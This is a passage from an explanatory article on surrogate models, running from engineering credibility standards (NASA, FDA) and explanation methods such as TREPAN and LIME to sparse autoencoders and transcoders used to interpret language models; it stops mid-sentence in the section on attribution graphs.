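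NASA turns the same idea into a grid. The rows describe the model's influence on a decision, from cases at the top where decision-makers have only the model to cases at the bottom where they have ample data from the real system in its real environment. The columns describe the worst consequence of a wrong decision, from little or no harm to death or the loss of a vehicle. In the table, "full" marks the clear candidates for complete compliance with the standard. "Discretion" means that managers and NASA's technical authority decide together, and a dash means that the case is not critical enough to call for compliance.

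| Influence of the model | Negligible consequence | Minor | Moderate | Significant | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling | – | discretion | full | full | full |
| Significant | – | discretion | discretion | full | full |
| Moderate | – | discretion | discretion | discretion | full |
| Minor | – | – | – | discretion | discretion |
| Negligible | – | – | – | – | discretion |

A surrogate can be validated only for a particular use, because the risks of relying on it vary widely from one use to another. A bad prediction wastes some wind tunnel time if engineers are using the surrogate to choose ten wing shapes to test, but it could kill people if they are using it to set the maximum load of an aircraft that nobody has tested.

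ASME's worked example of V&V 40, *An Example of Assessing Computational Model Credibility* (2026), assesses a model of the tibial tray, the metal plate of an artificial knee that sits on the shinbone. The model is used to identify the worst-case size for fatigue testing. A manufacturer can then test the strength of that size physically instead of relying on the model to predict it, though the test would still be misleading if the size were chosen wrongly.

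Aviation rules limit a model's influence more directly. US airworthiness rules for transport aircraft let a manufacturer show strength by structural analysis only if experience has shown the method to be reliable for that kind of structure. Seats must pass dynamic crash tests, or the manufacturer must support an analysis with dynamic tests of a similar seat. Certification by analysis therefore still starts from physical tests. In NASA's terms, the seat model can't reach the "controlling" row, because data from a similar system always exist.

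### The FDA's nine steps

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) extended the V&V 40 approach in its final guidance for medical devices, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). Pathmanathan (2024), who presented the guidance for the FDA in a webinar of the same title, describes a nine-step process.

The manufacturer begins with the question of interest, which has to concern the real world and be reasonably narrow. "Is the device safe?" is too broad. Pathmanathan's example is whether a device will resist fatigue fracture under the worst radial loads that the manufacturer expects. The manufacturer then defines the context of use, which in this example is to combine the model's predictions with physical fatigue tests and estimate safety factors. Next, the manufacturer assesses the model risk, which is the possibility that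 the model leads to a wrong decision that causes harm.

In the fourth and fifth steps, the manufacturer chooses what evidence to collect and how rigorous it should be. The FDA lists eight categories of evidence, including code verification results, comparisons with bench tests, comparisons with living patients or animals, and evidence that the model reproduces behaviour nobody built into it. For each planned piece of evidence, the manufacturer defines a scale of rigour and picks a target level based on the risk. For a bench test, the lowest level might be testing a single sample and the highest testing a statistically relevant number of samples.

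The sixth step is to argue, before doing the work, that the planned evidence would be enough if it turned out as expected. The manufacturer can show this plan to the FDA and get comments. After carrying out the plan, the manufacturer has to make the argument again with the actual results, then write a report. Making the argument twice is useful because a manufacturer will find it much harder to lower the standard after a disappointing result if the FDA has already seen it.

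The guidance covers models built from first principles, such as the laws of physics, and excludes standalone statistical and machine-learning models. Pathmanathan lists a machine-learning model trained on a physics simulation's results as a hybrid, and for hybrids the guidance covers only the first-principles part. A manufacturer who submits such a surrogate can therefore use the guidance to defend the simulation, but not to justify replacing it with the surrogate.

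The FDA's guidance on models in drug development also starts from a question of interest and a context of use. Another FDA document, as summarized by the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe), sets out seven steps for AI models that support decisions about drugs, with risk again depending on the model's influence and the consequence of error. NASA applies the same credibility and risk evaluation to machine-learned surrogates in critical decisions as to other models, but the developer should also provide evidence about the training data. There should be enough data to fit every parameter, and the data should cover abnormal as well as normal conditions. The developer should also look for coincidental patterns and check that the data aren't so clean that the model will fail on noisy real inputs.

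### The validation domain

NASA defines a model's domain of validation as the region that encloses all the points where the model has agreed with a test. Each output of the model can have its own domain. A proposed use can get the top grade only if it lies inside this domain and is nearly identical to earlier uses. NASA gives the example of a model that predicts the electric current from the International Space Station's solar panels when parts of the station shade them. The model uses a simplified geometry, but its predictions agreed well with readings from orbit over the full range of operation, so NASA rates it at level 4.

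A surrogate can be wrong in a narrow interval between two test points, even within its domain of validation. Engineers assume the physics makes such errors unlikely. This assumption is reasonable for a pressure that changes smoothly with speed, but less reasonable near a stall, where lift drops abruptly.

The boundary can also be misleading when there are several inputs. If an engineer tests a wing at high speed with a small angle to the airflow, and at low speed with a large angle, then a case with high speed and a large angle is within the tested range of each input, even though no test was near it. Also, when there are many inputs, much of the region is close to its boundary, where a surrogate has training cases on only one side. If each input can vary from 0 to 1, the share of the region within 0.05 of an edge is $1 - 0.9^d$ for $d$ inputs, or 27% for three inputs and 61% for nine.

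Kirsch, Rider and Fathi (2024), in *Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Model Predictions*, noted that engineers had no standard way to present the evidence for a surrogate. *Wholistic Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Model in an Aerodynamics Application* develops their assessment more fully, using a neural network that predicts the lift and drag of a standard symmetrical wing section, the NACA 0012. The network's inputs are the airspeed relative to the speed of sound, the wing section's angle to the airflow, and the Reynolds number, which is the ratio of inertial to viscous forces in the air. Kirsch and colleagues started from a NASA test case for turbulence models and added cases across a much wider range of conditions. They ran a conventional flow simulation for each case and used the results to train and test the network.

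They estimate the uncertainty of the simulation and the network separately, and carry out a V&V 20-style validation at the conditions where experiments exist. They also compare the network's performance near the edges of the training range with its performance further inside. Finally, they try to predict the validation error at conditions without an experiment by fitting a regression to the errors at some points and checking it on points they held back. This matters in practice because engineers seldom need a surrogate at exactly the conditions of an existing experiment.

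It isn't obvious how to measure distance from the training range. Schmidt and Platek (2023) studied a reduced-order model of the flow around a wing section whose shape could change. They split its error into the part due to keeping only a few directions and the part due to interpolating the coefficients between training cases. To identify misleading measures of distance, they compared the error with the distance from the training set as measured by the design parameters, the resulting flow and the actual shapes. Close to the speed of sound, a tiny change in the parameters can move a shock wave along the wing, so two designs with similar parameters may have very different flows.

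NASA allows engineers to use a model outside its domain of validation, since space missions often go where no one has data. It expects them to extend the domain with new tests whenever they can, and to report any use outside it as a caveat to the result. Reporting a caveat works when a human decision-maker has time to read it.

### A neural network in place of a trusted table

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers computed a large table with a score for each possible piece of advice, such as "turn hard left", in many situations. Because the table takes up a lot of memory, Julian, Lopez and colleagues (2016), in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained a neural network to approximate the scores, which reduced the storage by a factor of 1,000. The network is a surrogate for the table, and it should rank the same advice first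 even if its scores aren't exactly the same.

Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to make such a system certifiable in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*. They divide the possible situations into small boxes and use formal verification, an automated form of proof, to check whether the table supports all the advice the network could give within each box. The aircraft uses the network only in boxes where the proof succeeds. In the others, a safety net switches to the relevant part of the original table, which stays on board. The safety argument doesn't require the network to be accurate in those boxes, because the aircraft never uses it there. The memory saved depends on how many boxes pass.

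A network can agree closely with the table and still allow collisions, because each piece of advice changes the aircraft's path and therefore the next situation, so small differences can accumulate over an encounter. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) examined complete encounters and found collisions even under assumptions that favoured the network, with perfect sensors, immediate obedience to its advice and an intruder that flies in a straight line. Certifying bodies are interested in the distance between the two aircraft over the whole encounter, which a high rate of agreement on single pieces of advice doesn't determine.

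### Good process and accurate answers

Szabó, an engineer whose company sells simulation software, objects that the ASME and NASA standards mostly certify that a process was followed. He calls a model credible if somebody carried out suitable verification and validation, and reliable if its predictions are accurate enough for the decision. A model can comply fully with the standards and still have no error figure for the quantity that matters. In his example, an officer must decide whether to destroy a damaged helicopter or have it flown 250 miles for repair. The officer needs the probability that it will fail on the way, which a chart of scores from 0 to 4 doesn't provide.

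Szabó makes a more severe claim, that most past and present projects to develop models are "improper." *The demarcation problem in the applied sciences* (2024), which he wrote with Actis, classifies a project as improper if its formulation is inconsistent or if its methods can't estimate and control the numerical error in the quantities of interest. He gives no count of improper projects on his page, and his company would benefit if customers agreed with him. But the distinction between process and accuracy doesn't depend on this claim.

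He is right about the scores. NASA warns against combining them because the factors are largely independent, so an excellent peer review can't compensate for weak validation. But the standards require more than scores. NASA expects a team to define in advance what counts as a favourable comparison, and at the upper levels of verification the model's errors have to satisfy the project's requirements. The team must also report the uncertainty of the results and any acceptance criteria that the model failed to meet. NASA doesn't set the project's requirements, though, and the same result can pass or fail depending on what they are. If a project requires a model error of at most 3%, the result of $2 \pm 3$ newtons in 100 fails because the error could be 5%, but it passes if the project requires only that the ranges overlap.

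The FDA also leaves the required level of credibility open, and Pathmanathan explains how manufacturers should judge adequacy at the end, partly by comparing the predictions with the safety threshold. Suppose a model's error in the peak stress could be up to 10% of the stress that would break an implant. If the predicted stress is 40% of the breaking stress, the true value is at most 50%, and the model is good enough for this decision. If the prediction is 95%, the true value could be as high as 105%, so the same model can't rule out a fracture.

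## How do methods that see only inputs and outputs build and score a surrogate?

Anyone who can run a neural network on inputs of their choice can build a surrogate for it without looking inside, by fitting a readable model to the network's outputs. A global surrogate covers all inputs, while a local surrogate covers only those close to one example. In both cases, the choice of inputs affects the surrogate and its score.

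### One tree for the whole network

Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that turns a trained network into a decision tree. TREPAN first replaces the correct labels of the training examples with the network's outputs. It then grows the tree one test at a time, always at the leaf with the most room for improvement. To score a leaf, it multiplies the share of inputs that reach the leaf by the share of those for which the tree's and network's outputs differ. A test can check, for example, whether at least two of three conditions hold.

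An ordinary tree-learning program runs short of examples near the bottom of the tree, because every question divides the data further. TREPAN avoids this by generating new inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the way to a leaf and running the network on them. In the experiments, it used at least 1,000 examples to choose each question. But TREPAN draws each feature's value separately, so the new inputs can combine values that never occur together in real data.

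Craven and Shavlik limited the trees to 15 questions and tested them on four tasks. C4.5 is a standard program that learns a tree directly from the data.

| Task | Accuracy of network | Accuracy of C4.5 tree | Accuracy of TREPAN tree | Agreement of TREPAN tree with network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (DNA sites where gene reading starts) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
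| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in the US Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The TREPAN trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on every task, though the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. But TREPAN's promoter tree matched the correct answers more often than the network's answers. This task has only two possible answers, so the figures imply that the tree was right and the network wrong on nearly 6% of the test examples. The tree reproduced only about 40% of the network's mistakes, so an auditor who relied on it would miss the rest.

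### A linear formula around one input

A tree small enough to read may match a complicated network poorly. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, therefore match the network only near one input at a time, using a method called LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). To explain why a classifier assigned a text to some category, LIME deletes words at random, runs the classifier on each altered text, and fits a linear formula to the outputs, giving more weight to texts closer to the original. The user sees the coefficient of each word in the formula as the explanation.

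Let $x$ be the original input, $z$ an altered one, and $z'$ a list of ones and zeros that records which words of the original are still in $z$. LIME chooses

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}.$$

Here $G$ is the set of linear formulas, $D$ is a measure of distance, and $\Omega$ rules out any formula with more than $K$ words. The kernel width $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. Finding the exact optimum would take too long, so LIME first picks $K$ words with the lasso (a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero) and then fits their coefficients by least squares. For images, it greys out patches instead of deleting words.

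Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that some networks are too nonlinear for a linear surrogate to match them, even close to $x$. The choice of components also limits what LIME can explain. For example, the presence or absence of individual patches can't explain why a model labels sepia photographs as "retro".

### What the radius does to the explanation and its score

Suppose we want to explain the output of the target $f(x) = x^3 - x$ at $x = 0$. To keep the arithmetic simple, we spread the samples evenly between $-r$ and $r$ and weight them equally. The best-fitting line then has slope $\tfrac{3}{5}r^2 - 1$, and its root-mean-square error (RMSE) is about $0.151\,r^3$.

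| Radius $r$ | Slope of the surrogate | $R^2$ | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.85 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| 1 | −0.40 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| 1.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 0.64 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 4.40 | 0.78 | 4.08 |

At a radius of 1, the explanation is that raising the input lowers the output. At a radius of 2, it is that raising the input raises the output, and at 1.29 the input appears to have no effect. Each explanation accurately summarizes the average trend over its own range, so a user can't interpret the slope without knowing the radius.

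The two scores also rank the two radii differently. Increasing the radius from 1 to 3 raises $R^2$ from 0.70 to 0.78 but makes the typical error 27 times larger, because the target varies far more over the wider range. A researcher who picked the radius with the better $R^2$ would choose 3 and get the sign wrong for small changes.

The kernel width can greatly change LIME's error on real classifiers. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, measured the RMSE between the probabilities given by a black box and its surrogate on 50,000 samples within a radius tied to the kernel width. For a small neural network trained on wine data, LIME's average RMSE rose from 0.064 at a width of 0.1 to 0.811 at a width of 4. Always predicting 0.5 would give an RMSE of at most 0.5, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so at the larger width LIME did worse than a constant. LIME's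 default width grows with the number of features and is about 2.7 for these data, which Shrestha and colleagues argue is too large to count as local. However, a wider neighbourhood doesn't always raise the error. For a different classifier, trained on data about liver patients, the RMSE fell from 0.449 at a width of 0.3 to 0.023 at a width of 4.

Shrestha and colleagues replaced LIME's linear formula with one made of several linear pieces and drew the samples directly from the neighbourhood of interest. This reduced the RMSE by 65% on average compared with LIME, and by 32% compared with an earlier method that sampled the same way but used a single linear formula. So better sampling and a more flexible surrogate both help, though the more flexible surrogate makes the explanation longer.

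Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, instead scored surrogates by $R^2$ on altered inputs. The target was a neural network with four hidden layers, trained separately on eight datasets. LIME with a linear formula had an $R^2$ between 0.24 and 0.89. They also measured stability, or how similar the coefficients are when LIME runs again with new random samples. The linear formula's stability was at least 0.98 out of 1 on every dataset. On California house prices, its stability was 0.999 but its $R^2$ was only 0.30, so a user who reran LIME to check the explanation would get nearly the same coefficients each time despite the poor fit.

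Bouyahia and Kalogeratos's own surrogate, a decision tree with softened splits, had a higher $R^2$ than the linear formula on seven of the eight datasets and reached 0.96 on California house prices. On images of handwritten digits, its $R^2$ was 0.58, compared with 0.24 for the linear formula, but its stability was 0.82, compared with 0.98. These scores aren't directly comparable with those of Shrestha and colleagues, because the measures, networks and neighbourhoods all differ.

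### Matching the network and matching the data

Eshbaugh's clearest example of a surrogate that matches its network but predicts the data poorly uses medical insurance costs. A linear surrogate matched the neural network with an $R^2$ of 0.92. Against the actual costs, the surrogate's $R^2$ was only 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for a linear model fitted directly to the data.

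These numbers are less strange than they look. With $y$ for the true cost,

$$g - y = (g - f) + (f - y),$$

so the surrogate's mismatch with the network and the network's own error can add up or cancel out. If the network's predictions vary about as much as the true costs, an $R^2$ of 0.92 with the network is compatible with anything from about 0.59 to 0.99 on the true costs. The network's whole advantage over the ordinary linear model was 0.09, and the surrogate left 0.08 of the network's variance unexplained. That is room enough to lose most of what made the network worth using.

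A least-squares fit already finds the linear model with the smallest squared error on its training data, so a linear surrogate can't beat it there. Tree-learning programs choose one question at a time and don't generally find the best tree. That leaves room for a surrogate tree to do better, as TREPAN's trees did against trees learned from the data.

In a second experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network on California homes in the middle 80% of the income distribution. In that group, the network predicted true prices better than the surrogate, with an RMSE of 0.52 against 0.72. In the top 10%, where the network had no training data, the surrogate predicted better, with an RMSE of 0.84 against the network's 0.93. The surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 in both groups, so it did not indicate which model would predict better.

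### From average error to a single explanation

Fidelity is an average over sampled inputs, but the person who receives an explanation usually has a narrower question. Suppose a bank's model approves a loan, and the explanation mentions only the applicant's income and debts. The narrower question is how often the model would refuse another applicant with the same income and debts. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) call this rate the relevance error, $R$ (unrelated to $R^2$), and bound it using the overall fidelity error, $F$.

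They describe each input by $d$ yes-or-no features, coded as $+1$ or $-1$, and scale the target's output to lie between $-1$ and $1$. The explanation is a linear formula $w \cdot z$ with at most $k$ nonzero coefficients. It has to reproduce the target exactly at the input it explains, so $w \cdot x = f(x)$, a condition that they call anchoring. Let $A$ be the set of inputs $z$ for which the formula gives the same value as for $x$. The two errors are

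$$F = \mathbb{E}\big[\tfrac14 (w\cdot z - f(z))^2\big], \qquad R = \mathbb{E}\big[\tfrac14 (f(z) - f(x))^2 \,\big|\, z \in A\big].$$

If the target outputs only $+1$ or $-1$, then $R$ is the probability that an input in $A$ gets a different output than $x$ does.

Inside $A$, the formula's value is $w \cdot z = w \cdot x = f(x)$. Its error there is therefore the same as the difference between the target's answers for $z$ and $x$, and the average splits into

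$$F = P(A)\,R + P(\text{not } A)\;\mathbb{E}\big[\tfrac14 (w\cdot z - f(z))^2 \,\big|\, z \notin A\big].$$

The last term can't be negative, so $R \le F/P(A)$. If $F = 0.02$ and $P(A) = 0.1$, then $R$ is at most 0.2, so an explanation with an overall error of 2% can fail on up to one in five of the inputs it describes. This worst case occurs when all of the error falls inside $A$. A small $R$ doesn't guarantee a small $F$, because the formula may fit badly outside $A$.

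Koriche and colleagues also limit how small $P(A)$ can be. They sample neighbours of $x$ by changing each feature independently with probability $e^{-\sigma}/(1+e^{-\sigma})$, so here a larger $\sigma$ means a tighter neighbourhood, the reverse of LIME. All $k$ features in the formula keep their values with probability at least $(1+e^{-\sigma})^{-k}$, which gives

$$R \le (1+e^{-\sigma})^k\,F.$$

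For five features and $F = 0.02$, the limit on $R$ is 0.64 at $\sigma = 0$, about 0.096 at $\sigma = 1$ and about 0.025 at $\sigma = 3$. The bound gets tighter partly because it covers a smaller neighbourhood around the input. At $\sigma = 3$, a typical neighbour of an input with 20 features differs from it in only about one feature.

Computing $R$ exactly is hard because it requires counting over all the inputs in $A$. If five of 100 features are fixed, $A$ contains $2^{95}$ inputs. Even for a given formula, deciding whether $R$ is below a threshold is PP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem of deciding whether more than half of an exponentially long list of possibilities have some property. For neural networks with ReLU units (a common type that outputs zero for negative inputs), finding the best formula is even harder.

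Sampling can estimate $R$ for one formula unless very few samples fall in $A$, but it can't settle cases very close to the threshold. Searching for a good formula is slow because each candidate has its own set $A$. $F$ is easier to work with because the same samples can be reused for every candidate. In practice $F$ is itself an estimate, so the resulting limit on $R$ for the chosen neighbourhood holds only with high probability.

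LIME's formula doesn't have to satisfy the anchoring condition, so the bound doesn't apply to it. In Koriche and colleagues' experiments, LIME sometimes had a lower $F$ than their formulas but consistently had a higher $R$.

### When attributions cannot answer the question

LIME is one of many feature attribution methods, which give each feature a number for its contribution to an output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two other popular methods, measure contributions relative to a baseline, such as an all-black image or the average over the training data. SHAP averages the effect of adding a feature over all possible orders of adding the features. Integrated Gradients adds up the network's gradients along a path from the baseline to the input, so it needs access to those gradients as well as to inputs and outputs.

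Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that such methods can do no better than guessing at some basic questions, such as whether raising a feature would raise the output. Their theorem covers every method with two properties. Completeness means that the attributions $\Phi_j$ add up to the difference between the output and its average over the baseline distribution $\mu$:

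$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}f(X).$$

Linearity means that if the model is a sum of functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

An example with one feature, which is 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline, shows the problem. Model P is $f(x) = x$. Model Q rises steeply to 2 at $x = 0.5$ and then falls, following $f(x) = 3 - 2x$. Both models give 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method attributes 1 to the feature in both. Raising the input to 1.1 raises P's output to 1.1 and lowers Q's to 0.8. A user who has only the attribution sees the same value for both models, so she calls each one "falling" with the same probability $p$. She is then right about Q with probability $p$ and about P with probability $1 - p$. These add up to 1, as they would if she had tossed a coin. Linearity extends the example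 to more features, because one can add features that have no effect.

The theorem also requires a continuous range of values around the input, and part of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood that the question is about. The class of possible models must include models that behave the same way near the input but have many different piecewise-linear shapes further away. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this last condition, but linear models don't, and most attribution methods give the right answer for them.

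The proof concerns the worst case over all models in the class, so it doesn't imply that every SHAP explanation is misleading. But Bilodeau and colleagues also report failures on average, in theory for polynomial models and in experiments on eight datasets. The theorem doesn't cover LIME, which they class with the methods that look only near the input. Such methods can fail when the question is about the model's behaviour farther away. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives a different impossibility result, showing that attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, while attributions to whole groups can succeed.

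As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest defining the question precisely and running the model many times to answer it. For example, a user who wants to know whether a higher credit score would help can raise the score and see what happens to the output.

### Is a surrogate worth having?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that an explanation can't have perfect fidelity, because it would then equal the original model and nobody would need the original. She considers anything less too unreliable for decisions about parole or medical treatment, since an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. She recommends using a readable model from the start.

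Ribeiro and colleagues had acknowledged two years earlier that an explanation usually can't be completely faithful unless it fully describes the model, but they argued that it can still be faithful near one input. This avoids Rudin's dilemma, because even a surrogate that matches the network perfectly near one input can't replace it. LIME still needs the network to build a new surrogate for every new input.

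They also show that an imperfect explanation can be useful. One of their classifiers, which separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, was right on 94% of held-out examples. LIME's explanation for one post gave large weights to words such as "Posting", which comes from the message header. That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The explanation only had to suggest where to look, because anyone could then confirm the problem by counting words in the data.

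The 10% of cases in Rudin's example are also less of a problem than she suggests, because users can run both models on their own input and see whether they agree. Rudin's stronger objection is that a surrogate can agree with the model while using different features. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. According to Rudin, COMPAS may not use race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history, and a surrogate could reproduce the scores by using race in place of those two features. Changing only the recorded race and rerunning COMPAS would test this directly, but that requires access to the program.

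Rudin's advice to use a readable model instead works only for some tasks. She reports that three short rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, and that simple models often do as well as complex ones on data with meaningful features. Craven and Shavlik's networks beat the C4.5 trees by 3 to 13.5 percentage points, but Rudin would object to judging readable models by decades-old tree programs. No short list of rules can do the job of a large language model, so her advice doesn't help someone who has to audit such a model.

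## How are parts of a language model replaced by sparse features, and how is the match scored?

A surrogate fitted only to a language model's inputs and outputs can't show which internal steps led to an answer. So interpretability researchers also build surrogates for parts of the network, such as the activations at one point or the calculation inside one MLP layer.

Many of a language model's neurons, the individual numbers that an MLP layer computes on the way to its output, respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. The network represents a feature, such as "this text is in French", as a direction in the space of activations. A space of 1,000 dimensions has at most 1,000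 directions at right angles to one another, so any further features have to overlap with others. The overlap does little harm if only a few features are present at a time.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. It takes an activation $h$, a list of $m$ numbers, and computes

$$z = \sigma(Uh + b), \qquad \hat h = Dz + c.$$

The encoder $U$ turns the activation into a much longer list $z$, in which nearly every entry is zero. Each nonzero entry says how strongly one feature is present. The decoder $D$ has one column per feature, which is that feature's direction, and adds up the active directions to rebuild the activation. The residual is $h - \hat h$. In the original design, $\sigma$ is ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and training minimises

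$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i.$$

The penalty keeps most features inactive, but it makes the active ones too weak. Suppose an activation is 3 units long and points exactly along one feature's direction. The loss for a coefficient of $z$ is then $(3 - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is lowest at $z = 3 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, the autoencoder outputs a coefficient of 2.5 instead of 3.

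Newer designs avoid this. TopK autoencoders have no penalty on the size of $z$ and keep only the $k$ largest values for each token. JumpReLU autoencoders give each feature a learned threshold, set values below it to zero and leave the others unchanged. Their training penalises the number of active features, usually written $L_0$, instead of how strongly those features activate.

Researchers choose the number of features, and that number is weak evidence of how many the network has. Shi and colleagues report that an autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from the AI company Anthropic, had 34 million features, but only about 12 million were ever active.

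### Loss recovered

A small residual doesn't guarantee that the network would behave the same without it. To check, researchers put $\hat h$ back into the network in place of $h$, let the remaining layers run, and measure the loss, which is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the actual next token. They often report the result as "loss recovered",

$$\frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{surrogate}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}},$$

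where $L_{\text{ablated}}$ is the loss after ablating the activation altogether. A score of 1 means that the surrogate did no harm, and 0 means that it was as bad as the ablation.

The score depends heavily on the kind of ablation. Suppose the loss is 2.0 for the original model, 2.1 with the autoencoder in place, 8.0 with the activation replaced by zeros, and 3.0 with the activation replaced by its average over many inputs. Zeros do more damage because later layers rely on the constant part of the activation, which the average preserves.

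| Surrogate | Loss | Loss recovered (zero ablation) | Loss recovered (mean ablation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good autoencoder | 2.1 | 98% | 90% |
| Worse autoencoder | 2.3 | 95% | 70% |
| Always outputs the average | 3.0 | 83% | 0% |

If one paper reports 95% for the worse autoencoder and another reports 90% for the better one, a reader will rank them in the wrong order. A surrogate whose output doesn't depend on its input can still score 83%. Scores from different layers aren't comparable either, even with the same kind of ablation, because ablating some layers damages the model much more than ablating others. Raw losses avoid this problem. A rise of 0.1 in the loss means the probability of the correct next token falls by about 10%, as a geometric average.

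Loss recovered also can't detect changes that cancel out across tokens. If the surrogate makes the network better at predicting some tokens and worse at others, the average loss may stay the same, but the KL divergence between the original and new predictions would rise.

### Transcoders

An autoencoder describes what is in an activation but not how the network computed it. Between a feature before an MLP layer and a feature after it lies the layer's own nonlinear calculation, so the effect of one on the other changes with the input. A transcoder replaces this calculation. It has the same form as an autoencoder, but it receives the MLP layer's input and learns to predict the layer's output:

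$$\mathrm{TC}(h) = D\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Uh + b) + c, \qquad \text{loss} = \|\mathrm{MLP}(h) - \mathrm{TC}(h)\|^2 + \text{sparsity penalty}.$$

Because layers add their outputs to the residual stream, a feature $i$ with strength $z_i$ contributes

$$z_i\,\langle D_i, u_j \rangle$$

directly to the input of feature $j$ in a later layer, where $D_i$ is the direction that feature $i$ writes and $u_j$ is the direction that feature $j$ reads. If the feature has strength 2 and the inner product is 0.4, the contribution is 0.8. The inner product depends only on the transcoders' weights, so a researcher can compute it once for all inputs.

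However, it describes the transcoders, and it describes the network only if they approximate the MLP layers well. Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has used a bound on the approximation error to bound the resulting error in these contributions. A transcoder's residual therefore gives no error bound for the explanation, unlike the equation residual of a reduced-order model.

Published comparisons disagree about whether transcoders fit as well as autoencoders. According to Shi and colleagues, the researchers who introduced transcoders found them as good or better on three small models. The Gemma Scope team, which released a public collection of more than 400 autoencoders, found transcoders worse at all six layers it tested. Both teams say differences in tuning may be a cause.

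Networks often carry the same feature through many layers, and separate transcoders have to learn it again at each one. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a report from Anthropic, use a cross-layer transcoder instead, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and write to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. With $x^\ell$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^\ell$ for the MLP layer's output,

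$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^\ell_{\text{enc}}\,x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{\text{dec}}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

Training minimises the total over all layers of

$$\|\hat y^\ell - y^\ell\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\|W^\ell_{\text{dec},i}\|\,a^\ell_i\big),$$

where $W^\ell_{\text{dec},i}$ joins together everything that feature $i$ writes. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1. A very active feature therefore costs hardly more than a fairly active one, and the penalty comes close to counting features.

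Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. For Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million features and an average of 235 active per token had an error of 21.7%.

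### The replacement model and its exact local version

Replacing every MLP layer with the transcoder, while keeping the original attention layers, gives a complete surrogate of the network called the replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. Small errors build up because each layer receives inputs altered by the errors of earlier layers, and the transcoder was not trained on such inputs.

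Ameisen and colleagues kept only prompts on which the original model's top prediction was correct but its confidence was below 80%, to exclude trivial tokens such as the second half of a common word. Agreement on ordinary text is probably higher than 50%, but the filter also excludes every prompt on which the model was wrong, and an auditor may care most about those.

To explain a single answer, Ameisen and colleagues use a local replacement model, which they build separately for each prompt. They run the original network on the prompt and record the residual $y^\ell - \hat y^\ell$ at every layer and token. They then add these residuals back as constants, so that each layer's output is

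$$\hat y^\ell + (y^\ell - \hat y^\ell) = y^\ell.$$

They also freeze, at their recorded values, the attention patterns (how much each token's position draws on every other position) and the denominators of the network's rescaling steps. The resulting model matches the original network's activations and output exactly on this prompt.

That match does not show that the transcoder is accurate, because a transcoder that always output zero would also match exactly. The recorded residuals would then contain the whole output of every MLP layer. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point and becomes less accurate away from it. Even near that point, the local model may respond to internal changes differently from the network, so they test it separately by altering features and comparing the effects in both.

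### Attribution graphs

With attention and rescaling frozen, the only nonlinear steps left in the local model are the features' own thresholds. Every feature's input is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier parts of the model. An attribution graph shows these contributions for one prompt. It has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features and the most likely next tokens, plus an error node for each layer and token position, which carries the recorded residual. An edge from node $s$ to node $t$ has the weight

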